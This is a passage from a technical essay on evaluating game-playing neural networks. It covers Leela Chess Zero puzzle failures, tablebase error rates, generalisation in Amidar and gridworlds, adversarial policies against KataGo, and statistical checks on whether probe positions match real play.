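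Cruz also found weak effects from the solver's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh moves counting both players. On 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play, changing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network favour the other. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, but Cruz says the methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that had learned when a particular sacrifice works would also need information about the squares where pieces later land.

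The original filter kept only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela fails. They applied the output stage of Leela's network to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each layer would have chosen. Using otherwise similar filters, they found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. The comparable set of solved puzzles had 23,601.

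The network showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles too. A probe predicted the solver's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. So a failed puzzle doesn't show that the network lacks the tactic, just as a filled dead cell doesn't show that the Hex agent lacks the concept. Unlike filling a dead cell, though, these failures can lose half a point or more.

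Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe moves in the late layers. In the forgotten puzzles, 87% of solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. When they altered the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight on opposing threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

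In a tournament between moves read from different layers of Leela, the penultimate layer had a rating of 1,670 and the full network 2,268. The last layer therefore adds about 600 Elo points in ordinary play, even though most of the correct puzzle solutions disappear there, so keeping those solutions would not necessarily make Leela play better. Part of the gain may arise because the output stage was fitted to the last layer's activations, but safe moves are probably usually good ones. Sandmann and colleagues describe puzzles as adversarial by construction and think that these positions most likely never occurred in training.

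The failures also mostly disappear when the network uses search. With the search settings from Leela's training, the search visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of forgotten puzzles. A pass rate for the network alone can therefore be a poor guide to how much the failures weaken the full engine, although the engine may need more search time to find the move.

### Testing every position of an endgame

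An endgame tablebase is a database that gives the result under perfect play for every position with a certain set of pieces, so a test can use all of these positions instead of a selection. Tablebases now exist for up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used one to test Leela on endgames with three and four pieces, counting the kings. They counted symmetrical positions once and kept only positions where a wrong move could change the result.

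The study counts a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Each mistake therefore loses at least half a point against perfect play. Slow wins count as correct, so this criterion ignores the wasted moves that the Hex tests for dead cells penalise. The table gives error rates, calculated from the study's counts, for the strongest network in its series up to May 2021. Each side has a king and the piece named in the table.

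| Endgame | Positions tested | Errors, network alone | Errors, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 0.150% | 0.0018% |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 0.254% | 0.0029% |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 0.010% | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 0.441% | 0.0089% |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 0.142% | 0.0003% |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 0.240% | 0.0036% |
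| All six | 20,633,233 | 0.231% | 0.0035% |

An early, weak network from the same series made mistakes in 10.0% of the same positions without search and 0.83% with search. The strong network made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames with 400 simulations. Leela's networks have become stronger since 2021, so current error rates are probably lower.

Including every position removes sampling error but doesn't reproduce how often positions occur in games. Pawn against rook makes up 27% of the total because it has the most positions, not because it comes up more often in games. The error rate of the network alone could be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.44%, depending only on which of the six endgames arise.

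The error rate also depends on the mix of won and drawn positions within an endgame. With queen against rook, the network alone made mistakes in 2.01% of the drawn positions and 0.15% of the won ones. Haque and colleagues report that 3.4% of the positions were draws, although their error counts imply about 5%. If half of the queen-against-rook positions in real games were draws, the error rate would be about 1.1%, more than four times the figure in the table.

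Most positions in a tablebase also look unlike those that competent players reach. On an empty board, a queen attacks about 23 of the other 63 squares on average, so it attacks the rook immediately in roughly a third of random placements. In a game, the defender would seldom leave the rook there unprotected. Many of these positions are easy, but others are strange in ways that may make them harder.

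Haque and colleagues found that the network made more mistakes at winning distances that few tablebase positions have. The network learned from self-play games, not from the tablebase, so a distance that is rare in the tablebase could be common in its training data. A scarcity of training examples may explain the mistakes, but the rare distances may also be the hardest. Haque and colleagues leave counting the self-play positions to future work. That count would supply the missing n(s), and the tablebase already supplies ℓ(s). If Leela consults tablebases during play, as it can, the network's mistakes in these endgames do no harm, whatever its error rate.

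The amount of search also affects individual results. In one position with a pawn on each side, the network's policy favoured the winning pawn move, but at every tested budget up to 1,600 simulations, the search chose a king move that only draws. The engine played the winning move consistently from about 2,700 simulations. A test on this position would therefore record a pass for the policy alone, a failure at 1,600 simulations, and probably a pass at tournament settings.

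### Puzzle scores and playing strength

Puzzle scores and playing strength usually rise together when networks differ greatly in strength. In Sandmann and colleagues' comparison of layers, both improved towards the end of the network. The relation is much weaker among networks of similar strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning a chess network that plays without search. The self-play version with the highest puzzle accuracy scored 94.90%, which is 1.05 percentage points above the original network. Its rating fell by 5.8 Elo points, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

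This result is unsurprising given the formula for points lost per game. Suppose the agent meets one puzzle-like position per game and each failure loses a full point. A gain of 1.05 percentage points is worth 0.0105 points per game, or about 7 Elo, and would take thousands of games to detect. At the rate of one puzzle per 68 games, the gain would be about 0.1 Elo.

A lower frequency can explain why strength doesn't rise, but not why it falls. In the same work, a control version tuned on puzzles became much weaker at chess, even though the researchers had removed the test puzzles from its training set. One possible reason is that every puzzle contains a decisive move. Puzzle accuracy therefore measures how often the network finds a decisive move when one exists, which is equivalent to a probe's true positive rate. It doesn't measure how often the network tries such a move in positions that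 have none. The invented counts below assume that 50 positions in 10,000 contain a sound sacrifice.

| Sacrifices in 10,000 positions | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ones that the network plays | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Unsound ones that the network plays | 10 | 50 |

Puzzle accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, but the network makes one more good sacrifice and 40 more bad ones. A puzzle collection does not reveal this problem because it contains no ordinary positions in which the tempting sacrifice fails.

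Converting puzzle scores into playing ratings is also risky because Lichess puzzle ratings reflect how hard the puzzles are for the site's users. Lichess calculates these ratings by treating each attempt as a game between the solver and the puzzle. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses them to measure difficulty and notes that nobody has calibrated them for language models. A model that solves half of the puzzles rated 1,980 may fail many puzzles that people find easy, and it may not play like a person with that rating.

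Measured playing strength also depends on which positions the agent faces, and these vary with its opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* cites an earlier chess transformer whose rating differed by about 600 points depending on whether it played humans or other engines.

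## When positions the agent rarely meets still matter

Drawing every test position from the play distribution gives the right average for the games sampled, and a position that arises once in a million games hardly affects the agent's results in them. But an agent can do well in those games by repeating what worked in training, and a new opponent can lead it into very different ones.

### Repetition in Amidar

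Witty and colleagues define three forms of generalisation. The weakest, "repetition", is good performance in on-policy states. Interpolation requires the agent to choose good actions and estimate values accurately in off-policy states, and extrapolation requires the same in unreachable states.

They tested all three in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment. The episode ends if one of five enemies touches the player. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which takes the pixels of the last four frames, estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

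In Amidar, the player always starts in the same place and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so the same actions always produce the same game. An agent can therefore earn a high score by learning what amounts to one long route.

Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways. In each, the agent took control after 100, 200, and so on up to 900 steps.

- **Random actions:** the agent played the first steps itself, then took 10 or 20 random actions before continuing.
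- **Human starts:** four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over partway through 75 of their action sequences.
- **Agent swaps:** a differently trained agent played the first steps. Five agents served as substitutes.

The researchers wrote their own version of the game, Intervenidar, to create unreachable states by changing the board before an episode. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four of the 88 segments as already filled, or started the player in a random place away from the enemies.

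The agent did worst with filled segments and random starts, where it mostly stood still and many episodes ended before it had crossed any segment. In one example, filling a single segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this brought the board closer to completion. In the ordinary game, the errors in its value estimates were scattered evenly around zero, but in off-policy and unreachable states the estimates were always too high. The overestimates were larger and the episodes shorter in unreachable states than in off-policy ones.

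A low reward could also mean that the changed game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each changed version.

| Change to the game | Reward of an agent trained on it, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Added segment | 94% |
| Random start | 90% |
| Filled segments | 77% |
| Shifted enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |

Random starts and filled segments are clearly learnable, so difficulty doesn't explain why the original agent's performance collapsed on them. The 14% is odd, since fewer enemies should make the game easier. That agent probably trained badly, so it is a poor measure of the condition.

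The off-policy rewards are harder to interpret because an agent that takes over from another player after 900 steps has fewer segments left to fill and may start next to an enemy. The value error is more informative here because it compares the agent's estimate with the reward it then earns from the same state.

AlphaZero would probably be less brittle than this agent, since randomised openings keep it from learning a single route. But you can't tell a brittle agent from a robust one by its score in ordinary episodes. When Witty and colleagues began every training episode with 50 random actions, the agent scored higher in every condition, and almost twice as high from human starts and in all the unreachable conditions. Longer training raised the ordinary score but slightly reduced generalisation.

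### Reachable and unreachable tasks

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) later examined why varied training states help, in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions can lead to it from a training start. This category combines the on-policy and off-policy states of the Amidar study, without its probability threshold.

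Their test environment was a gridworld of four rooms, where the agent walks through doorways to reach a goal. A new starting square is reachable if the doorways and the goal match a training task, because the agent could have walked to that square during training. A new arrangement of doorways is unreachable, because no action moves a doorway. An agent that had learned the right action in every reachable state would perform perfectly on reachable tasks without generalising, so only unreachable tasks could test whether it generalises.

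Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer trained agents from 40 starting states and varied how long the agents kept exploring, from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000. The agents performed almost equally well on the training tasks. But those that had explored longer did better from 40 new reachable starts and from 40 starts with unfamiliar doorways.

Those agents did better on reachable tasks because they had practised more of the relevant states. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement on unreachable tasks with a small maze in four training versions. Each version has its own background colour and starting point, and the goal is always in the centre. Along the best routes, the colour alone determines the right move, so the agent can learn a rule such as "on blue, go down". Away from those routes, the right move varies within each colour, so the colour no longer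 predicts it. The colour is a confounder like those that mislead probes, but here it misleads the agent.

Their method, also called Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps that ignore the reward. The agent then trains normally from wherever it ends up, without using the exploratory steps as training data. In the maze, this made the agent much better with new colours. The results were mixed on Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. With only five runs per game, the method made no significant difference on 11 games, appeared to help on three and appeared to hurt slightly on two. The researchers suspect that the exploration phase found too few new states.

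Training on a wider variety of states seems to help most when the agent also learns correct values for them. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) trained agents on 200 four-room tasks and tested them on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test results with two different learning algorithms. A rival method that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the state space but generalised less well, and its value estimates were less accurate. The researchers say that their results don't fully isolate the effect of accurate values.

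In chess and Go, every legal position can be reached from the start of the game. But an agent can train on only a tiny fraction of these positions, so it can't pass a broad test just by having learned the right move in each one.

### An opponent who chooses the positions

The same weakness can lose an agent far more value against one opponent than against another. The value lost per game is Σ n(s) ℓ(s), where n(s) is how often position s arises and ℓ(s) is the value lost there. A new opponent changes n(s) but not ℓ(s).

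Suppose a weak spot arises in one self-play game in 10,000 and always makes the agent lose a full point. The agent then loses an average of 0.0001 points per game to it in self-play, and a sample of 1,000 self-play games has about a 90% chance of containing no example. Against an opponent who can steer nine games in ten into the weak spot, the same network loses 0.9 points per game, so the base rate measured in self-play is too low by a factor of 9,000.

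In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a weak spot in KataGo. They trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary searched ahead before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This let it look for moves that work against KataGo in particular, even if a competent player would easily refute them.

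Wang and colleagues first trained an adversary that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A hard-coded rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so they trained a second adversary against the corrected program.

The second adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table gives its results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

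| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% figure is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, because it comes from only 50 games.

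The adversary beats KataGo even though it loses to human amateurs. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before it loses the ring. Its predictions are therefore much worse in these games than in self-play, and testing them on self-play positions would not have revealed the problem. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

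An opponent still can't produce every legal position, because the agent chooses its own moves. Wang and colleagues make this point about concurrent work by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly at low search by adding two moves to the board. In the resulting history, KataGo had just made a seemingly poor move. If KataGo would never make that move, no opponent can produce the position. The off-policy positions that matter most for security are those an opponent can reach while the agent plays normally.

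Ordinary matches are a poor guide to this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared card-game agents that were closely matched head to head and found them 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The size of that gap is uncertain because the training was run only once against each agent.

### Defences against the cyclic attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, after which it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

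*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

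| Defended player | New attack | Defender's visits | Won by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
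| After nine rounds | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The defences did make attacks take more compute, and the separately trained attack on the nine-round defender almost stopped working at 4,096 visits. They also worked well against the attacks they had trained on. With at least 16 visits, each new defender usually beat all earlier adversaries. But the next adversary found another version of the ring, with a different size, location or group of stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and the new versions no harder to deal with.

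A tactical test made of known ring positions would therefore have greatly overestimated the defenders' robustness. The same caution applies to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which started games from ring positions in Wang and colleagues' collection. A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers lost to the attack in 23.91% of these games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a fixed set of positions, and an adversary trained against the new network might find others where it loses.

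Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. Both sides in self-play share the misjudgement, so neither has much reason to attack a ring, and the training games contain few of the positions that would correct the error. If so, the network misjudges these positions because self-play rarely produces them, and a sample of self-play games will contain few of them for the same reason.

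The published measurements against newly trained adversaries appear to end in 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack and describes MADRID, a method that, without training an adversary, searches for situations in which an agent fails. KataGo released its first official support for transformer networks in July 2026 and added the first ones to its public training run in August. It is unclear how well these networks resist ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer gives reason to doubt that they do, but it was a weaker player and had trained only on its own self-play games.

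### Rules and memory in Othello-GPT

Unfamiliar positions can also help to show whether a network has learned a rule or memorised examples. Othello has about 1.9 billion legal sequences of twelve moves, and Othello-GPT's synthetic training set contains only 20 million games. Nearly every test game therefore follows a twelve-move opening that isn't in the training set, so the model can't be looking up whole games.

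Li and colleagues also tested memory with a model trained without games that open with C5. Its overall error rate was 0.02%, so if a quarter of the test games open with C5, the error rate in those games can't be much above 0.08%, even if every error occurred there. The model doesn't need to have seen an opening to predict legal moves after it, but this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar boards, because the boards in these games overlap with those from other openings.

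Li and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by changing the board state encoded in the network's activations. They used a nonlinear probe to read the board from the activations, then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They ran the later layers on the adjusted activations and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They tested 1,000 cases in which legal play could produce the altered board and 1,000 in which it could not.

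| Average number of errors in the predicted moves | Possible boards | Impossible boards |
|---|---|---|
| Activations left unchanged | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| Activations adjusted | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards never occur in a legal game, so the model can't have memorised which moves are legal on them. Its later layers must compute legal moves from parts of the board in a way that still works when those parts are combined in new ways. This is also evidence that the model uses the representation the probe found.

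However, each of these impossible boards differs from an ordinary board in one square. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of squares running out from it, and every one of those lines may be common in training even if the whole board is impossible. The results therefore don't show how the model would perform on a board with 30 discs scattered at random.

The intervention also supplies a board that the model would normally have to work out from the moves. The MetaOthello model described earlier had trouble with that step, as its representation of the DelFlank board deteriorated on rare sequences. A network can therefore apply the rules correctly to an impossible board and still fail in a legal game because its representation of the board is wrong.

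### Which positions suit which question

| Question | Suitable positions |
|---|---|
| How many points does a weakness cost against the usual opponents? | Positions from games against those opponents, at their natural frequencies |
| Does the network represent a concept in the games it normally plays? | Positions from those games, with extra examples if the concept is rare |
| Can an opponent exploit the agent? | Positions that a newly trained adversary reaches against this version of the agent |
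| Will the agent cope with a different start or a disturbance? | Off-policy positions produced by the expected change |
| Has the network learned a rule that extends beyond its training examples? | New combinations, including impossible boards, that differ from familiar ones in one known respect |

For the last two questions, a failure is easier to interpret if another agent or a simple program can do the task, as the separately trained agents could in Amidar. An average over the unfamiliar positions means little unless their frequencies correspond to something outside the test.

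Whether a failure matters can also depend on how the agent is used. Go players both play against KataGo and use it to analyse positions. In a game, KataGo's own moves limit which positions can arise, but a user who sets up a position for analysis can place the stones anywhere.

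## Checking whether probe inputs match the positions of real play

A probe's score applies to real play only if the probe set resembles the positions of real play in the respects that affect the probe. A researcher can check this by choosing a target distribution, then comparing simple features, training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and looking for probe positions that have no counterpart in play.

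If a program can label the concept, the researcher should also score the probe on positions from real play and use the four steps to help explain any difference in score. If only human experts can label it, the researcher can still follow the steps, because almost all of them work without labels.

### Step 1: Choose a target distribution

"Real play" can mean several distributions, and a probe set may match one of them but not another.

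| Target distribution | What a match would support |
|---|---|
| Positions in the training buffer | The network has trained on positions like these |
| Self-play at match settings | The score applies to games between copies of the agent |
| Games against stated opponents | The score applies to those matches |
| Positions evaluated during the search | The score applies to the network's actual inputs |

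The last target, the positions the network evaluates during search, is easy to overlook. In AlphaZero, each simulation normally ends with the network evaluating a new position. At 800 simulations per move, the network can evaluate hundreds of positions for each one that occurs in the game, and in many of them a player has just blundered. Positions where the side to move can capture the queen can therefore be much more common among the network's inputs than in the games.

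The agent should play the recorded games with the search budget, noise and opening choices of its real use. For example, the Hex agents that Lovering and colleagues studied used 64 search nodes per move in matches against MoHex and played without the swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening move. Self-play with 800 nodes or with the swap rule would give a different distribution of positions. An agent that plays without randomness may repeat the same game, so it helps to count the distinct games in the record.

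The tests below assume that positions are independent. Taking one position from each game roughly satisfies this, but it gives short and long games equal weight. To match how often positions occur in real play, the researcher can pick games with probability proportional to their length and then draw one position at random from each.

### Step 2: Compare simple features

The researcher next compares the two sets on features such as move number, material, number of legal moves, the network's value estimate and the share of positions with the concept. Comparing whole distributions is more informative than comparing averages, because a set of only openings and endgames can have the same average move number as a set of middlegames.

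For numerical features, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) ran this test on each feature separately and divided the significance level by the number of features, so that testing more features wouldn't produce more false alarms. On image data, these separate tests detected artificial changes about as well as joint tests of all the features. They worked best on the outputs of a network already trained to classify the images. The equivalent in a game would be the agent's own policy and value estimates.

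In large samples, the size of a gap matters more than its statistical significance. With five features and 10,000 positions in each set, a gap of about 2.3 percentage points is statistically significant but may hardly affect the probe.

The sets can also match on every feature separately and still differ in how the features combine. For example, half the positions in each set might be endgames and half might contain queens, but the queens might appear mostly in middlegames in one set and mostly in endgames in the other.

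Balanced probe sets differ from play in concept frequency by design. If a concept is present in half of the probe set and 1% of play, a classifier that detects only the concept can tell probe positions from play positions with 74.5% accuracy. The researcher should therefore compare the two sets separately for positions with the concept and positions without it.

### Step 3: Train a classifier to tell the sets apart

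A classifier can find combinations of features that the researcher didn't think to compare. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from the two sets and label each by its source.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
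4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the accuracy that guessing could produce.

If the two distributions are identical, the accuracy on n held-out examples has a mean of ½ and a variance of about 1/(4n). Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. The table applies both results at the 5% significance level.

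| Held-out positions | Accuracy needed | Power if the classifier's true accuracy is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 99% |

A classifier trained to tell probe inputs from positions in real play can have an accuracy close to chance even when the probe set lacks an important kind of position. If that kind makes up 4% of play and the two sets otherwise match, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of only 52% on an equal mix of the two. If it makes up 0.1% of play, the figure is 50.05%.

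As with probes, all positions from one game belong in the same part of the split, because near-copies in both parts would raise the accuracy above 50% even if the two sets came from the same distribution.

Unequal set sizes can make the classifier miss a difference between the probe set and real play. If 80% of the examples come from play, a position that is three times as common in the probe set still has a 57% chance of coming from play, so a classifier that minimises its total errors may label everything "play". *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests moving the classifier's cutoff, but sampling equal numbers from each set is simpler. Counting only right and wrong answers also lowers the test's power, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out. A measure that uses the classifier's probabilities, such as AUROC, loses less information.

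### What high and low accuracies mean

An accuracy near 50% means only that this classifier found no difference with this much data. Rabanser and colleagues changed sets of images and trained a classifier to separate the originals from the changed ones. It detected 21% of the changes with 100 samples, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. Some of the changes it missed were very slight.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The first is to split the positions from play randomly into two halves by game and check that the classifier can't separate them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with two samples of papers on one subject, and their test gave a false alarm in 0.2% of 500 trials at a 1% significance level. The second is to replace a known share of one half, say 10%, with constructed boards and check whether the classifier can now separate the halves. If it can't, then finding that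 it also can't separate the probe set from play is only weak evidence that the two match.

A test can separate two sets of inputs with high accuracy because of a trivial difference between them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's tests separated real photographs from computer-generated ones almost perfectly, however good the generated pictures looked, by detecting a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. To compare the content of the pictures, they switched to features from a network trained on natural images.

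Constructed chess positions can contain similar giveaways, such as a move counter at zero or an empty record of the previous seven boards. A network that doesn't receive the move counter can't be affected by it, but AlphaZero receives the earlier boards, and their absence may change its activations. One way to check whether such differences affect the probe is to train a second classifier to distinguish constructed positions from real ones using the activations that the probe reads. If the classifier can't do so, the differences probably don't affect the probe.

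Even a difference in the activations may be harmless if it lies in directions that the probe ignores. Rabanser and colleagues found such a case in photographs of rotating objects. Their test easily distinguished views at 0°–175° from those at 180°–355°, but an object classifier trained on the first group was just as accurate on the second.

To judge whether a difference is harmful, they propose labelling the examples that most clearly belong to the target set and measuring the original model's accuracy on them. They call access to correct labels a strong assumption, but for many board-game concepts a short program can compute these labels.

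When labels are scarce, another method is to train a group of classifiers to agree on the original data and disagree on the new data, as Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) did in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. If the classifiers can disagree widely, the original data doesn't determine the answers for the new data. The same idea could work for probes. With thousands of activations and a small probe set, many different weight vectors may fit equally well, and the researcher can measure how much their predictions differ on positions from play.

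### Estimating how much more common a position is in play

The classifier's probabilities also show where the sets differ and by how much. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) derives the relation from Bayes' theorem. Let π(s) be the classifier's probability that position s comes from play, and n_play and n_probe the numbers of training examples from each set. The ratio of the two distributions is then

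r(s) = p_play(s) / p_probe(s) = [π(s) / (1 − π(s))] × (n_probe / n_play).

Suppose the classifier trains on 8,000 positions from play and 2,000 from the probe set, and gives a certain position a 50% chance of coming from play. The odds are 1, so the ratio is 1 × 2,000/8,000 = 0.25, which means positions like this one are four times as common in the probe set as in play. Without the correction for sample size, they would seem equally common.

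The estimate depends on the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities, which can be far too extreme even when the classifier labels nearly every position correctly. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes ratios only for examples outside the classifier's training data, and requires researchers to set any cap on extreme values in advance and report it. Researchers can also average the ratio over held-out probe positions. If the ratios are correct, this average equals the share of play that the probe set covers, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.6 means that either 40% of play lies outside the probe set's range or the ratios are wrong.

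The ratios are least reliable when the sets hardly overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at m and −m. The logarithm of their ratio is a straight line with slope 2m, which logistic regression can represent exactly. When m is 5, however, samples of a few thousand almost never overlap. A steeper slope then always fits the samples better, so the fitted slope grows without limit instead of settling at the correct value of 10.

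Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this problem the "density chasm". They observed it when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats. At that divergence, a typical example from one distribution is about e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely under that distribution as under the other. More data helps very slowly, since the error in their test case fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

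Rhodes and colleagues create a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier in the chain trains on one pair of datasets but has to estimate ratios for examples unlike those in either. Rhodes and colleagues had considered this mismatch and found no harm from it in their experiments. For board positions, their method would also create odd boards, with some squares from a constructed position and the rest from a real one. A researcher who only wants to check a probe set can usually skip this method, because a density chasm already shows that the set is a poor substitute for real play.

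### Step 4: Look for positions with no counterpart in play

Rare gaps hardly change a classifier's accuracy, so the researcher has to look for them directly. Because middlegame positions hardly ever recur in large games, the researcher has to compare features instead of exact boards.

One method is to group positions by a few features, such as stage, material and presence of the concept, and count the probe positions and play positions in each group. Groups that occur in play but are missing from the probe set are a more serious problem than groups that differ only in frequency, because reweighting can't make up for missing groups. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also states this limit on reweighting.

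A researcher can also measure the distance from each probe position to the nearest recorded position from play, using either the features or the network's activations. For comparison, they measure the same distance for fresh positions from play. A probe position that is farther away than 99% of the fresh ones is probably of a kind that rarely or never occurs in play.

Both methods can miss a mismatch in anything they leave out. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when many inputs share the same reduced description, the inputs can change while the descriptions stay the same. The choice of features also affects the ratios. The rules determine a concept's label, so identical boards have the same label in both sets, but boards that share only the chosen features can have different labels. For example, among positions at move 30 with equal material, a concept might be present in 5% of those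 from play and 50% of those in the probe set. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates ratios from a network's learned features and has to assume that these preserve everything relevant to the label.

### Concepts that never appear in the sample

If a concept has base rate b, the probability of not seeing it in n independent positions is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on b of about 3/n. For a concept that never appears in 10,000 positions, the bound is about 0.03%.

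That bound still allows the concept to occur fairly often. With 80 positions per game, a base rate of 0.03% is 0.024 positions per game, so a concept that lasts for one position could occur in one game in 42. The researcher would need about three million independent positions to lower the bound to one position in a million.

The bound is too low if the positions aren't independent. For example, 10,000 positions could come from only 125 games of 80 positions each. If the concept is a pawn structure that lasts for most of a game, the sample is closer to 125 independent observations than to 10,000, and the bound is about 2.4%. Checking many concepts also requires higher bounds. For 95% confidence that the bounds on 100 unseen concepts all hold, each has to rise from 0.03% to about 0.076%.

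The bound also applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled, not to games against a new opponent.

### Comparisons in published work on games

Few published studies seem to compare test positions with positions from play, and none of the studies of game-playing agents described so far reports the full procedure. Lovering and colleagues, for example, don't measure how far their Hex boards differ from self-play. Lomasov and colleagues chose their Chess960 positions to match the complexity of those in the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 expert-selected chess positions. This makes the two test sets more comparable, but neither is a sample of the model's games.

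*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* comes closer by counting how many short runs of moves its test sequences share with the training games. For an agent that learned by playing, the nearest equivalent is in the Amidar study, where Witty and colleagues used the activations of the network's last layer to measure how far each altered starting state was from the training data. The agent did worst on the states with filled segments and random starts, which were also the farthest from its training data.

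This result supports using activations in step 4, but Witty and colleagues note that a network could also fail by treating different states as the same. Judged by their activations, such states would appear close to the training data, so a researcher should also measure distances in features of the board. Witty and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to measure whether supposedly off-policy states differ from the ones an agent meets.

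### A set of constructed boards that fails the check

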